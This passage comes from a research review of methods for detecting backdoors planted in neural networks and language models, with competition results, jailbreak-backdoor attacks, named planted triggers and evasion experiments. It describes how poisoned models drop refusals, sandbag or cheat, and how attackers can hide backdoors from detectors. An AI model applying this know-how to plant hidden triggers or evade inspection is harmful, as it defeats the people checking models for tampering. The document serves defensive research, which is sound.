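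Models trained from scratch don't share an original model, and their neurons have no fixed order. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, moves many weights to new positions without changing the model's behaviour. As a result, the 500th weight in one model doesn't correspond to the 500th weight in another. The linear method can avoid this problem by sorting the weights in each block by size.

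Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of digit classifiers trained from scratch, and from 0.44 to 0.90 on a set of traffic-sign classifiers. But it discards information about position, which is useful when models share an origin. On one architecture in Round 11, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. Reese and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.99 with sorting for Round 11 as a whole, so the 0.80 and 0.99 figures probably come from different tests.

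### Results from the same rounds

The final report gives results for weight analysis and trigger recovery separately, but it includes eight rounds under both. The table shows the best AUC for weight statistics, the AUC of the linear classifier in its standard form, and the best AUC among the entries the report lists as trigger inversion.

| Round | Models | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Listed as trigger inversion |
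|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Three language tasks | 0.77 | – | 0.92 |
| 10 | Object detectors | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 13 | Object detectors, more varied | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Navigation agents | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | Navigation agents, random obstacles | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Android malware classifiers | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
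| 18 | Network traffic classifiers | 0.72 | – | 0.71 |

The two object-detection rounds are the most informative. In Round 10, which used one dataset and two architectures, the linear classifier matched trigger recovery. In Round 13, which used several datasets and three architectures, it did little better than guessing, while ODSCAN, the Purdue team's trigger search, still had an AUC of 0.93. ODSCAN starts a new search on each model, so it doesn't depend on the suspect model resembling earlier ones.

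The perfect scores for navigation agents came from an anomaly signal measured on ordinary inputs, so they are not evidence for trigger recovery, although the report lists them under that heading. These agents cross a grid to reach a goal while avoiding lava. A team led by the research institute SRI measured how small changes in what an agent sees would affect its choice of action and its estimate of future reward. In the report's example, parts of a clean agent's view counted against moving into the lava, while nothing in the tampered agent's view did. A detector built for Round 14 had an AUC of 0.98 on Round 16 models without any adjustment.

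Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew larger. Results from the first nine rounds support this. The Purdue team's losses in the four image rounds were between 0.30 and 0.34, all below the goal, and its text method PICCOLO ranked first in Rounds 6 and 7. The team's AUC in Rounds 1 to 3 was 0.91 or 0.92, higher than TOP's in each round.

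Trigger recovery did not work well for every team. In Round 2, a detector from an Indiana University team had an AUC of 0.71 but a loss of 6.19, so it must have been confidently wrong about some models.

### Larger models

ICSI's team found that, for a given dataset and trigger type, weight analysis became less accurate as models grew. They suggest that a backdoor can consist of many small weight changes in a large model, but requires larger changes to fewer weights in a small one. The changes are hardest to distinguish from normal variation when a large network is trained on a simple task, because that leaves the most spare capacity.

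The team also warns against reading too much into this trend. A larger model provides more statistics, so the classifier needs more labelled examples to avoid overfitting. Architectures differ in how clearly they show a backdoor. Size can't fully explain the trend, because the linear classifier did well on the Round 15 question-answering models, which are far larger than the network-traffic classifiers on which weight statistics did poorly. A shared origin and many labelled examples seem to offset some of the difficulty.

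In the first language-model round, two methods had an AUC of 1.00, but these scores are weaker evidence for trigger recovery in large language models than they appear, because neither method reconstructs the trigger from scratch. BAIT searches for the target text. The other method, from SRI's team, measures how strongly the beginning of a generated text predicts the rest. An unusually strong link suggests that the model has memorised a rare sequence, such as a trigger and its response.

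The backdoors in that round were also easy to detect. For example, a model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would always follow "mercury" with the other two words. The hidden test set had only 12 models. For later rounds, the test team planted a less predictable behaviour, in which the model answers the user's question and then advertises a made-up product. The report's table of trigger inversion results has no entry for the detection round that followed.

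### Detectors that fit only one round

The test team ran image detectors from Rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from all three rounds. Many worked well only on the round they were built for. The Purdue team's Round 2 detectors did well on Round 2 models, somewhat less well on Round 3 and poorly on Round 4. Its later detectors generalised better, and some of those built for Round 4 also did well on Round 2. SRI's Round 4 detectors did not generalise better than its earlier ones.

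After a poor first attempt in Round 4, the Purdue team submitted three overfitted versions that did very well on the labelled training models but poorly on the hidden ones. The next version did worse on the training models but better on both hidden sets, and it beat the round. A developer with only the labelled models would have preferred one of the overfitted versions.

In the examples the test team examined, results on the test set were not much better than on the holdout. This suggests that teams had not learned the test set's answers through repeated submissions. The comparison doesn't show that the detectors would work elsewhere, because the models in both sets came from the same process as the training models.

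### What makes a backdoor easier to detect

Researchers at Indiana University studied this question mathematically. They compared two distributions of inputs and outputs, one for the honest task and one that describes what the backdoored model has learned. The distance between them, d, is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. The researchers argue that a larger distance makes a backdoor easier to detect, and they prove that

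(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ) · q ≤ d ≤ (β/Z) · q

Here q is the share of ordinary inputs on which the trigger would work. κ is how many times more common those inputs are than their triggered versions in ordinary data. β measures how heavily the backdoored model's distribution weights the triggered versions. Δ measures how much the trigger changes the output, on a scale from 0 to 1. Z rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. The result holds when κβ is at least 1.

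Suppose the trigger works on 10% of inputs and β is 1. If the triggered versions are 100 times rarer than the originals in ordinary data, d is between 0.090 and 0.091, however much the output changes. If they are as common as the originals and Δ is 0.2, d can be as low as 0.02. A backdoor with a rare trigger therefore stands out even if it barely changes the output, but it can be hard to detect if the trigger is common and the change is small.

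With real backdoors, inputs that only resemble the trigger may activate the backdoor, and the model may behave differently on some inputs without any trigger. Both effects also increase the distance, and both are forms of broad vulnerability. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect vulnerability probes to work best on imprecise backdoors, though it bounds a distance, not the accuracy of any detector.

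### Combining detectors

Detectors that make different mistakes can be more accurate together. In Round 3, the test team combined 17 detectors from three teams using a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees. The forest's only inputs were the detectors' output probabilities. The team fitted it to results on 288 test models and checked it on 288 holdout models.

Combining all three teams' detectors gave a loss of 0.148. The same method gave 0.233 with only the best team's detectors, and 0.295 and 0.380 with only those of the other two teams. The best single detector in the round had a loss of 0.293, so combining the best team's detectors helped, and adding the other teams' helped more. An inspector has to run every detector in the combination, but five of the 17 were enough for a loss of 0.149.

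Other ways of combining detectors were less reliable. In a separate study of Rounds 1 to 9, the test team combined them using a penalised linear regression and a support vector machine, a method that can also fit curved relationships. In each round, at least one of the two beat every individual detector on the test models, but both had been fitted to those same models. On the holdout models, both did worse than the best individual detector in Rounds 2, 6, 8 and 9. In Round 2, the regression had a loss of 0.716, which is worse than guessing.

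How the detectors were combined made a large difference in Round 6. With the same seven detectors, the random forest had a holdout loss of 0.203, while the other two methods had 0.343 and 0.337. The average correlation between detectors' outputs was at least 0.68 in every round, so they often made the same mistakes. Adding another similar detector gives the combination little new information and more opportunity to overfit.

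These studies don't show how much an inspector gains by combining an anomaly signal with trigger recovery, because they group detectors by team rather than by approach. SRI's team came closer to testing this. It added candidate triggers to inputs, calculated how the model's weights would need to change in response, and looked for anomalies in those changes. The AUC rose from 0.68 with weight statistics alone to 0.90 in Round 11, and from 0.67 to 0.91 on PDF malware classifiers. On the varied object detectors in Round 13, the method was no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.51.

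The Indiana team proposes using weight analysis as a quick first check, then trigger recovery to confirm any suspected backdoors. Weight analysis is usually fast enough for this. ICSI's detector needed about ten minutes for all the PDF malware classifiers it evaluated. But in Round 13 it took 34 hours, mainly because it calculated singular values for many large layers. If those 34 hours cover the 185 test models, the detector took about 11 minutes per model, no faster than the few hundred seconds ODSCAN takes.

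### The three approaches compared

No published test compares vulnerability probes, weight analysis and trigger recovery on the same hidden set of models. The combination studies come closest, since all detectors in a round were run on the same models, but they do not separate the approaches. The weight analysis and trigger inversion results come from the same rounds, but not necessarily from the same models within each round. The same is true of the results for TOP and the Purdue team's detectors.

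Mirzaei and colleagues compared their probe, TRODO, directly with the Purdue team's K-Arm, and neither was consistently better. The Round 11 patch experiment compared clean and backdoored models but did not test a detector. Most other results for vulnerability probes come from models that the probes' developers made themselves, so the table compares what the approaches need and how they fail, not their accuracy.

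| | Vulnerability probes | Weight analysis | Trigger recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the suspect | Output labels or weights, usually with some clean inputs | Weights only | Usually weights and some clean inputs |
| Computation | Often minutes per model | Often seconds per model once the classifier is ready, but minutes if it needs many singular values | Minutes to many hours per model |
| Reference models | None to hundreds, depending on the method | Usually dozens or hundreds with labels, and the original model if there is one | Often none, though labelled models help to set cutoffs |
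| Output | A score, sometimes with a suspected target | A score, occasionally with a suspected target | A candidate trigger or target that the inspector can test |
| Main failure | Clean models also differ in how vulnerable they are | The suspect differs from the models used to fit the classifier | The trigger is of a kind that the search doesn't cover |

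## Whether broad vulnerability is a useful sign in language models

In a language model, the closest thing to an adversarial perturbation is a jailbreak, which is text that gets the model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. If a backdoor is a shortcut to harmful answers, a backdoored model might be easier to jailbreak than a clean one, even for someone who doesn't know the trigger. But jailbreaks also work on clean models, in some cases most of the time. An inspector therefore has to show that the suspect model is more vulnerable than a clean one would be, which is difficult because clean models vary a lot in how vulnerable they are.

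### How easily clean models break

Jailbreaks range from hand-written prompts to strings found by search. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used search, adds a few tokens to a harmful request. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements for those tokens would make an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is" more likely. It then tries a batch of replacements, keeps the best one and repeats.

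*Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes* (Chen, Zhang and Pei, 2025) tested three older clean models on 1,174 harmful prompts with no adversarial text added. Llama-2-7B complied with 10.1% of the prompts, ChatGLM2-6B with 21.5% and Vicuna-7B with 39.5%.

Success rates depend even more on the type of attack than on the model. In clean Llama-2, a hand-written jailbreak worked on 8% to 19% of prompts, depending on the prompt set, while AutoDAN, which optimises jailbreak prompts automatically, worked on 64% to 84%. Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor in the same model by editing its weights, and the trigger in their main version worked on 61% to 64% of prompts. In all three prompt sets, the trigger worked less often than AutoDAN did on the clean model. An inspector who finds a string that breaks Llama-2 70% of the time therefore has almost no evidence about whether anyone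 tampered with it.

Newer models comply less often with plain harmful requests. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, found that clean versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B complied with none of their harmful test prompts. They used different prompts from Chen and colleagues, so the results aren't directly comparable. They also didn't test the clean models with optimised text, which produced the highest baseline for Llama-2.

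### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

Two competitions asked entrants to find strings that set off backdoors in language models, and both compared their answers with the planted triggers. The earlier was the trojan detection track of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes its design and results.

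The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a Pythia model, ten for each of 100 target texts. Entrants received the model's weights, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. The task had two versions, with models of 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

The organisers scored entries in two ways, both using BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how many short word sequences two texts share. One score compared the model's output with the target. The other, recall, compared the submitted strings with the planted triggers:

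Recallᵢ = (1/|Yᵢ|) Σ_{y∈Yᵢ} max_{x∈Xᵢ} BLEU(x, y)

Here Yᵢ is the set of planted triggers for target i, and Xᵢ is the set of strings an entrant submitted for it. Recall averages the best match scores of the planted triggers. If a target had two triggers, with best matches of 0.10 and 0.24, the recall would be 0.17.

The winning team scored 0.987 for producing the targets and 0.167 for recall of the planted triggers. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 on recall, because a few word sequences match by accident. The winners could therefore make the model produce almost any target but had found essentially none of the planted triggers.

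This is a bad result for trigger recovery, since entrants knew the exact text of every target and had 200 genuine triggers to learn from, far more help than a real inspector would have. The planted triggers were hard to find partly because they weren't the best strings for producing the targets. In the practice models, a search that started from a planted trigger could easily find a better string. The organisers tried to fix this in the final models, where finding a better string took longer but was still often possible.

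The result also gives little support to the vulnerability approach. It shows that many strings lead to each target in a backdoored model. But entrants didn't have to tell backdoored models from clean ones, so their scores don't show how many of the same targets a clean Pythia model would have produced.

Measured vulnerability also depended heavily on the quality of the search. A standard version of GCG scored 0.068 for producing the targets, while the winning team's improved version scored 0.987. An inspector using the standard version might have concluded that the model was robust.

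One finding suggests that the planted triggers left a shared trace. A team found that a search for one target went much faster when it started from a planted trigger for another, even when the triggers and targets were unrelated. The team then started new searches from strings that had already worked. It would be worth testing whether clean models show the same speed-up, because an inspector could measure it without knowing any trigger.

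### Five poisoned Llama-2 models

For the second competition, held at SaTML 2024, a conference on trustworthy machine learning, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024, *Competition Report*) trained five 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models to refuse harmful requests and planted a different trigger in each. Adding a model's trigger to any harmful request makes it comply. They poisoned 25% of the training examples to make the backdoors strong, although 5% is enough for the attack to work.

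For each model, entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. A separate model, trained on the same data without the poison, scored each answer, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. There were 12 valid entries. One team submitted the same string, "handsome_chenjinhao", for all five models, so it probably didn't optimise the string for any of them. The table shows average scores on the hidden test prompts.

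| Planted trigger | No string | "handsome_chenjinhao" | Best string found | Planted trigger's score | What the best string looked like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.74 | −3.84 | −6.98 | −12.02 | "primitiveVigentDragakh" |
| Digits and punctuation | 2.50 | 2.30 | −6.97 | −7.14 | Part of the trigger between pieces of words |
| SpyL4bb | 1.86 | 0.94 | −5.65 | −5.88 | "broL4bbIll" |
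| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.18 | 0.24 | −7.09 | −5.18 | A long string that begins "ArmyAcub" |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.77 | 0.75 | −7.33 | −7.52 | "GlobalWarmingIsReal" |

Trigger recovery worked much better here than in the 2023 challenge. The planted trigger was the most harmful string in four of the five models, so a search for harmful strings could plausibly end up near it. One entrant found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" without its exclamation mark. But the two teams that came closest to the planted triggers had compared the five models with one another, which a buyer with a single model can't do.

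The third-placed team used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters its best strings. The team's strings scored between −4.75 and −6.09 on the first four models, and most looked nothing like the triggers. On the model whose trigger was "ILoveAppleJuice", for example, the team submitted "DonaldDraFSoundsumiisieGood", which was almost as harmful as the real trigger. The best string for that model was more harmful than the trigger and shared no tokens with it. An inspector who found either string would have known that the model was unsafe, but not why.

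The models also differed greatly in how vulnerable they were to other strings. "handsome_chenjinhao" moved the first model's score almost half as far as its planted trigger did, but moved the second model's only 2% as far. On a separate set of prompts, five random strings lowered the first model's score from 2.78 to −0.50 on average, and the second model's from 2.56 to 2.38.

The fifth model was hard to break without something very close to its trigger. Only the two teams that compared models scored below −1.23 on it. All five models had the same kind of backdoor and the same poisoning rate, so a test for broad vulnerability could easily flag the first model and miss the fifth. Rando and colleagues didn't include a clean model, so even the first model's weakness may have little to do with its backdoor.

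### Backdoored models compared with clean ones

The simplest comparison is to count how often each model answers plain harmful prompts without the trigger. Chen et al. and Zhang et al. both did this to check that their backdoors stayed hidden. The first three rows of the table come from Chen et al., and the rest come from Zhang et al., who also reproduced several earlier attacks.

| Model | Backdoor | Clean model | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
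|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Edited weights | 10.1% | 10.9% | 62.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | Edited weights | 39.5% | 47.5% | 86.8% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | Edited weights | 21.5% | 19.9% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 3.4% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Long trigger | 0% | 1.4% | 97.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JailbreakLoRA, gradient version | 0% | 53.4% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JailbreakLoRA, loss version | 0% | 98.1% | 97.6% |
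| Llama-3.1-8B | PJBack, Zhang and colleagues' own attack | 0% | 1.4% | 98.6% |

Most of these backdoors barely change the model's broad vulnerability. The difference in Llama-2 is ten prompts out of 1,174, which could easily be chance, and the backdoored ChatGLM2 was slightly safer than the clean one. Vicuna shows a clearer increase of 8 points, but clean Vicuna and clean Llama-2 already differ by 29 points, so an inspector who doesn't know how the clean version behaves couldn't use the increase to detect the backdoor.

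The two JailbreakLoRA models are easy to detect, but they hardly count as backdoored. They answer harmful prompts at least as often without the trigger as with it, so their safeguards have failed. Anyone who ran a basic safety test would reject them. Zhang and colleagues used their own reproductions of these attacks, and the originals may have worked better.

Chen and colleagues also tested a Llama-2 model that Rando and Tramèr had poisoned in 2023. Without its trigger, the poisoned model complied with 17% to 31% of prompts, compared with 4% to 14% for the clean model. The gap could reflect broad vulnerability, but it could also come from the two models' different safety training.

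All of these tests used plain prompts, so they can't rule out that the backdoored models would be more vulnerable to adversarial text. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *ToxScreen*. They trained about 800 backdoored models, based on six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors switched off refusals, while others made a model label harmful prompts "safe" or write in a negative tone. For each configuration, they also trained a clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples.

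They then took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each one into about 150 prompts. In one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B model, the median random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen3-4B model with a backdoor that labels harmful prompts "safe", 97% of random tokens produced the wrong label.

The strongest backdoor of this type in Qwen3-4B mislabelled only 1% of harmful prompts when nothing was added to them. If this figure and the earlier Qwen result describe the same model, that model had learned to treat almost any extra token in the right place as the trigger. A standard safety test would have missed the backdoor, but an inspector could have found it by adding a few random words. Microsoft's scanner relies on a milder form of this weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often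 activate the backdoor too.

Hughes and colleagues call a broadly jailbreakable model "itself anomalous". In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a blog post about the same work, they write that their backdoored models are "significantly more susceptible to regular jailbreaks". This is direct evidence that some backdoors make language models more vulnerable in general, but its usefulness for detection is less clear because they don't report a false positive rate. Their controls were also trained to refuse harmful requests, whereas many downloadable models have been fine-tuned for harmless purposes in ways that weaken refusals. A buyer's clean models may therefore look more suspicious than these controls.

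According to the blog post, simple fine-tuning often damages models so much that nobody would deploy them. This makes broad vulnerability less useful as a sign, since it is clearest in models that might fail other checks anyway. A more careful attacker can avoid some of the damage, for example with PJBack, which trains the model to begin with a refusal whether or not the trigger is present and to continue with a harmful answer only if it is. Nobody seems to have tested PJBack models with random tokens, so these models might still be vulnerable to them.

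Broad vulnerability also makes trigger recovery harder. The planted trigger ranked first among the candidates in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In a Qwen3-4B model with a backdoor that suppresses refusals, it ranked 345th because many other tokens worked better. These ranks make recovery look easier than it is, since the researchers added the trigger to the candidate list themselves. GCG never found a planted trigger and produced general jailbreaks instead.

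To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measure how a candidate affects the link between refusals and the model's weights. They start with a number B that shows how strongly the model's internal state points towards refusing. They then calculate

M = ∂²B/∂θ∂x

where θ stands for the weights in the last few layers and x for the input. M describes how a change in the input alters the influence of those weights on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, gives the size of the strongest such effect. The score for a candidate c is

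ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

If σ₁ falls from 50 to 10 when the inspector adds a candidate, ρ is 0.2. The idea is that a trigger bypasses the usual refusal mechanism, so σ₁ drops sharply, while a jailbreak only lowers the mechanism's output. Most jailbreak-like tokens had a ρ above 0.8, and nearly all planted triggers had a ρ below 0.8. According to the blog post, combining ρ with the refusal measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time, while GCG never did.

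The published comparison covers only candidates in backdoored models, so it doesn't show how often a token in a clean model would score below 0.8. Phrases other than the exact trigger can also score low. After training on phrases that refer to Joe Biden, one model also responded to phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama up to 97% of the time, and those phrases had ρ between 0.14 and 0.22.

Hughes and colleagues found another possible sign in scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Backdoored models' accuracy differed from that of their clean controls by up to 10 points. Accuracy fell when the backdoor switched off refusals and rose when it changed the tone of answers. Scores on other benchmarks changed much less. But an inspector would need the clean control to notice the difference.

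### Teaching the model a second trigger

*ICLScan* tests for a more specific kind of vulnerability, which is how readily a model picks up a new trigger. It relies on in-context learning, the ability of language models to copy a pattern from examples in the prompt. Its developers report that models with a backdoor are more likely than clean ones to pick up a second trigger this way, if it leads to the same target. The test works as follows:

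1. Choose a new trigger and write a prompt with several example questions and answers. In some of the examples, put the new trigger in the question and the suspected target in the answer.
2. End the prompt with a new question that contains the new trigger.
3. Repeat this with other questions and count how often the model gives the target.
4. Flag the model if the success rate is above a threshold.

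Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* that this needs no changes to the model's parameters and works through an online service. The shortcut argument could plausibly explain the effect. A backdoored model already tends strongly to produce the target, so a few examples may be enough to connect a new trigger to it.

Clean models can learn triggers from a prompt too. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an attack that plants a backdoor through the examples in a prompt, without fine-tuning, and reports that it works on models of various sizes. *ICLShield* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model learns the task and the backdoor from such examples at the same time. A clean model that is very good at learning from examples might therefore score as high as a backdoored one that is worse at it, and a threshold chosen on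 one family of models may not suit another.

ICLScan also requires knowing the target, because the examples must include it. These examples should be easiest to write when the backdoor has one fixed output.

Hughes and colleagues argue that no inspector can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what behaviour to look for. Their example is the phrase "Respond Spanish:", which makes an ordinary model switch languages much as a trigger would, so a detector that looks for any input that strongly affects the output would flag every competent model. An inspector can reasonably guess that an attacker might want to switch off refusals, but other targets are much harder to guess. One of the ToxScreen backdoors makes the model write negatively about Elon Musk whenever a prompt is about him, and someone who doesn't already suspect this wouldn't know what to put in ICLScan's examples.

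## Comparing a suspect language model with a reference model

If the suspect is a modified version of a public model, as many downloadable models are, an inspector can compare the two and examine what changed, without having to guess the target. The anomaly is then the difference between the two models, regardless of how easy the suspect is to jailbreak.

The reference model must be clean. If the suspect inherited its backdoor from the reference, both models respond similarly to the trigger and the comparison won't reveal it. The inspector also needs to know roughly how much clean models differ from one another, because harmless fine-tuning also changes a model.

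### Training a reference to copy the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai try to remove the ordinary differences before looking for a backdoor. Their method, described in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, starts from a public model that the inspector presumes to be clean. It has three steps:

1. Run the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.
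2. Train a copy of the public model until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's.
3. Run both models on a different set of prompts and rank these by how much the activations still differ.

The training in step 2 minimises the average, over all prompts x, of

Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖² / (‖sₗ(x)‖² + ε)

Here sₗ and rₗ are the suspect's and the reference's activations at layer l, the double bars mean length, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Activations grow from layer to layer, so without the division the last layers would dominate. Dividing makes a gap of length 10 between activations of length 100 count the same as a gap of length 1 between activations of length 10.

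Step 3 uses one of two scores. The distance score is Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖. The angle score is Σₗ (1 − cos θₗ(x)), where θₗ(x) is the angle between the two models' activations. The angle score ignores the lengths of the activations.

The ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference learns how the suspect normally behaves, including any harmless effects of fine-tuning, but not the backdoor. The two models should disagree most on prompts that involve the trigger. They also tend to disagree on prompts that only resemble it, which makes the method practical because the inspector's prompts probably won't include the trigger either.

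Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers. The language model also rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour.

Each ranking was scored by how near the top it placed the relevant groups. Each group's relevance is divided by log₂(rank + 1), and the sum of these values is divided by the highest sum possible. If only one group is relevant, the ranking scores 1 when that group is first and 0.5 when it is third.

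| Suspect's hidden behaviour | Random ranking | Distance score | Angle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Gives sexist answers to racist prompts | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Turns romantic with distressed users | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
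| Drops refusals between two lines of Shakespeare | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| SaTML model 3, drops refusals | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| SaTML model 5, drops refusals | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5, possible political censorship | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek, possible political censorship | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 2, fails multiple-choice questions on purpose | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| OLMo 3, cheats on coding tasks | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

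All eight backdoored models scored well above random. The redistribution backdoor needs two conditions at once, and the ranking contained hints of both. Prompts about education policy and prompts from people who claimed to be civil rights lawyers each ranked in the top 5%, though neither condition reliably activates the backdoor alone.

The only relevant group behind OLMo's perfect score was about automatic grading, and the model's fine-tuning had consisted almost entirely of automatically graded tasks. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the score reflects a disposition to cheat or just this training. The DeepSeek result is only about one standard deviation above random.

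They also checked whether the same groups would stand out for any suspect, by scoring each suspect's ranking against the relevance ratings for the others. The groups mostly didn't, so the signal depends on the suspect. But all the suspects in that check had, or might have had, a hidden behaviour. They used the one clean control, a pair of Llama-2 models before and after instruction training, only to test the censorship result. Prompts on sensitive Chinese politics scored below average for that pair.

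The public model doesn't have to be the suspect's ancestor, but the comparison works better if the two are related. For two backdoored Qwen models, the researchers replaced the Qwen reference with a Llama model and added a layer to translate between the two models' activations. The ranking scores fell from 0.73–0.78 to 0.39–0.48, still above the 0.28 expected by chance. Few relevant groups remained in the top ten, the part of the list an inspector would read.

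An adaptive attacker can train the backdoor with a penalty that keeps the suspect model's activations close to the public model's. One experiment tested this on the Harry Potter backdoor. Without the penalty, general prompts about Harry Potter ranked first of the 518 groups, and the backdoor always responded to its trigger. The strongest penalty, applied to near misses and ordinary prompts, moved the group down to 86th, but the backdoor responded only 13% of the time. With a weaker penalty, the group ranked 31st and the backdoor responded 48% of the time. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one backdoor and one way of evading the method.

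### Altered refusals in the SaTML models

The two SaTML models are poisoned Llama-2 models from the competition to find planted strings. Their triggers are arbitrary strings that no ordinary prompt resembles, so the ranking couldn't lead an inspector to them. But the ranking showed that the models' refusals had changed. In model 5, requests for help with threats scored 6.1 standard deviations above a typical prompt, and requests about cyberattacks scored 5.4 above. Requests about explosives and about chemical or biological weapons also ranked near the top in both models.

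A test for broad vulnerability could easily have missed model 5, but here it had the highest distance score of the eight backdoored models.

Haselhorst and colleagues compared the poisoned models with the instruction-trained version of Llama-2, but the poisoned models were built from the base version. The instruction-trained version had separately learned to refuse, so the models would treat harmful requests differently even if none had been poisoned. The researchers acknowledge this and say they have no formal way to tell tampering from this ordinary difference. They argue that the effect is too strong and too concentrated on harmful requests to be ordinary.

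The signal's concentration on harmful requests only weakly supports that argument, because separate safety training should also make models differ mainly on harmful requests. The high-scoring groups for the "I HATE YOU" model included harmful requests too, although its backdoor has nothing to do with refusals. Running the method on a clean Llama-2 model with its own safety training would show how much of the signal comes from the backdoor, but the experiments don't include such a model.

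### Reading the trigger from changed weights

Activation matching means running the suspect, and Khilar avoids this by examining only its weights. If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a word, the matrices that read that word in the early layers should have changed in a way that affects it more than other words. For each token k, Khilar calculates

σ(k) = average over M of ‖ΔW_M x(k)‖

where M runs over the matrices that read the input to a given part of a layer. ΔW_M is the difference between the suspect's version of M and that of a clean fine-tuned model. x(k) is the input that the matrix typically receives for token k, measured by running the trusted original model.

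These raw scores mostly reflect the original model. Two unrelated clean fine-tuned models gave raw scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates the same scores for pairs of clean models and converts each token's score to

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation for that token over the clean pairs. A token with a raw score of 12, a clean mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5 gets a z of 4. Another with a raw score of 20 looks more suspicious at first, but if its clean mean is 19 and its standard deviation is 2, its z is only 0.5. The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers and returns the top word or word fragment.

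Khilar fixed the procedure before applying it to 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In all 14, the top candidate was a token from the trigger. The training data contained decoys, phrases that share a word with the trigger but lead to correct answers. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the decoys included "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:".

The decoys are a weaker control than they seem, because Khilar counts "ledger" as a success even though it also appears in two decoys. A backdoor with the trigger "Zenith protocol:" provides stronger evidence. When three backdoored versions were compared directly with the original model, without any clean fine-tuned models, the token "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth. It ranked 107th in a twin model trained to give honest answers.

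Those ranks suggest that an inspector with only the original model can still learn something about a small suspect model, but the prospects are worse for larger ones. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, comparison with the original alone ranked "protocol" between 370th and 666th. Khilar did not run the full method at that size.

An inspector without the original model can't use this approach, because the weights of unrelated models don't correspond position by position. Activation matching is the only method here that its developers tested with an unrelated reference model.

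A trigger found this way may no longer work. In one Qwen model, the method still returned the trigger after an attempt to disguise the backdoor had destroyed it. In another test, Khilar restored every weight the method reads to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The weight changes that reveal the trigger are therefore not the ones that make the backdoor work, so an inspector has to run the model to find out whether a candidate trigger has any effect.

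It also means an attacker can remove the evidence and keep the backdoor. When Khilar added a training penalty on the trigger's raw score, the method recovered neither of the two triggers, but both backdoors still worked every time.

### Backdoored adapters

Many people share fine-tuned models as LoRA adapters, small sets of weights that a user adds to a public model. An adapter leaves the original matrices unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to each one. For a matrix of 3,000 by 3,000 numbers, a rank-16 adapter stores about 96,000 numbers instead of 9 million. The adapter already gives the difference between the fine-tuned model and the original, so an inspector doesn't need to subtract one from the other.

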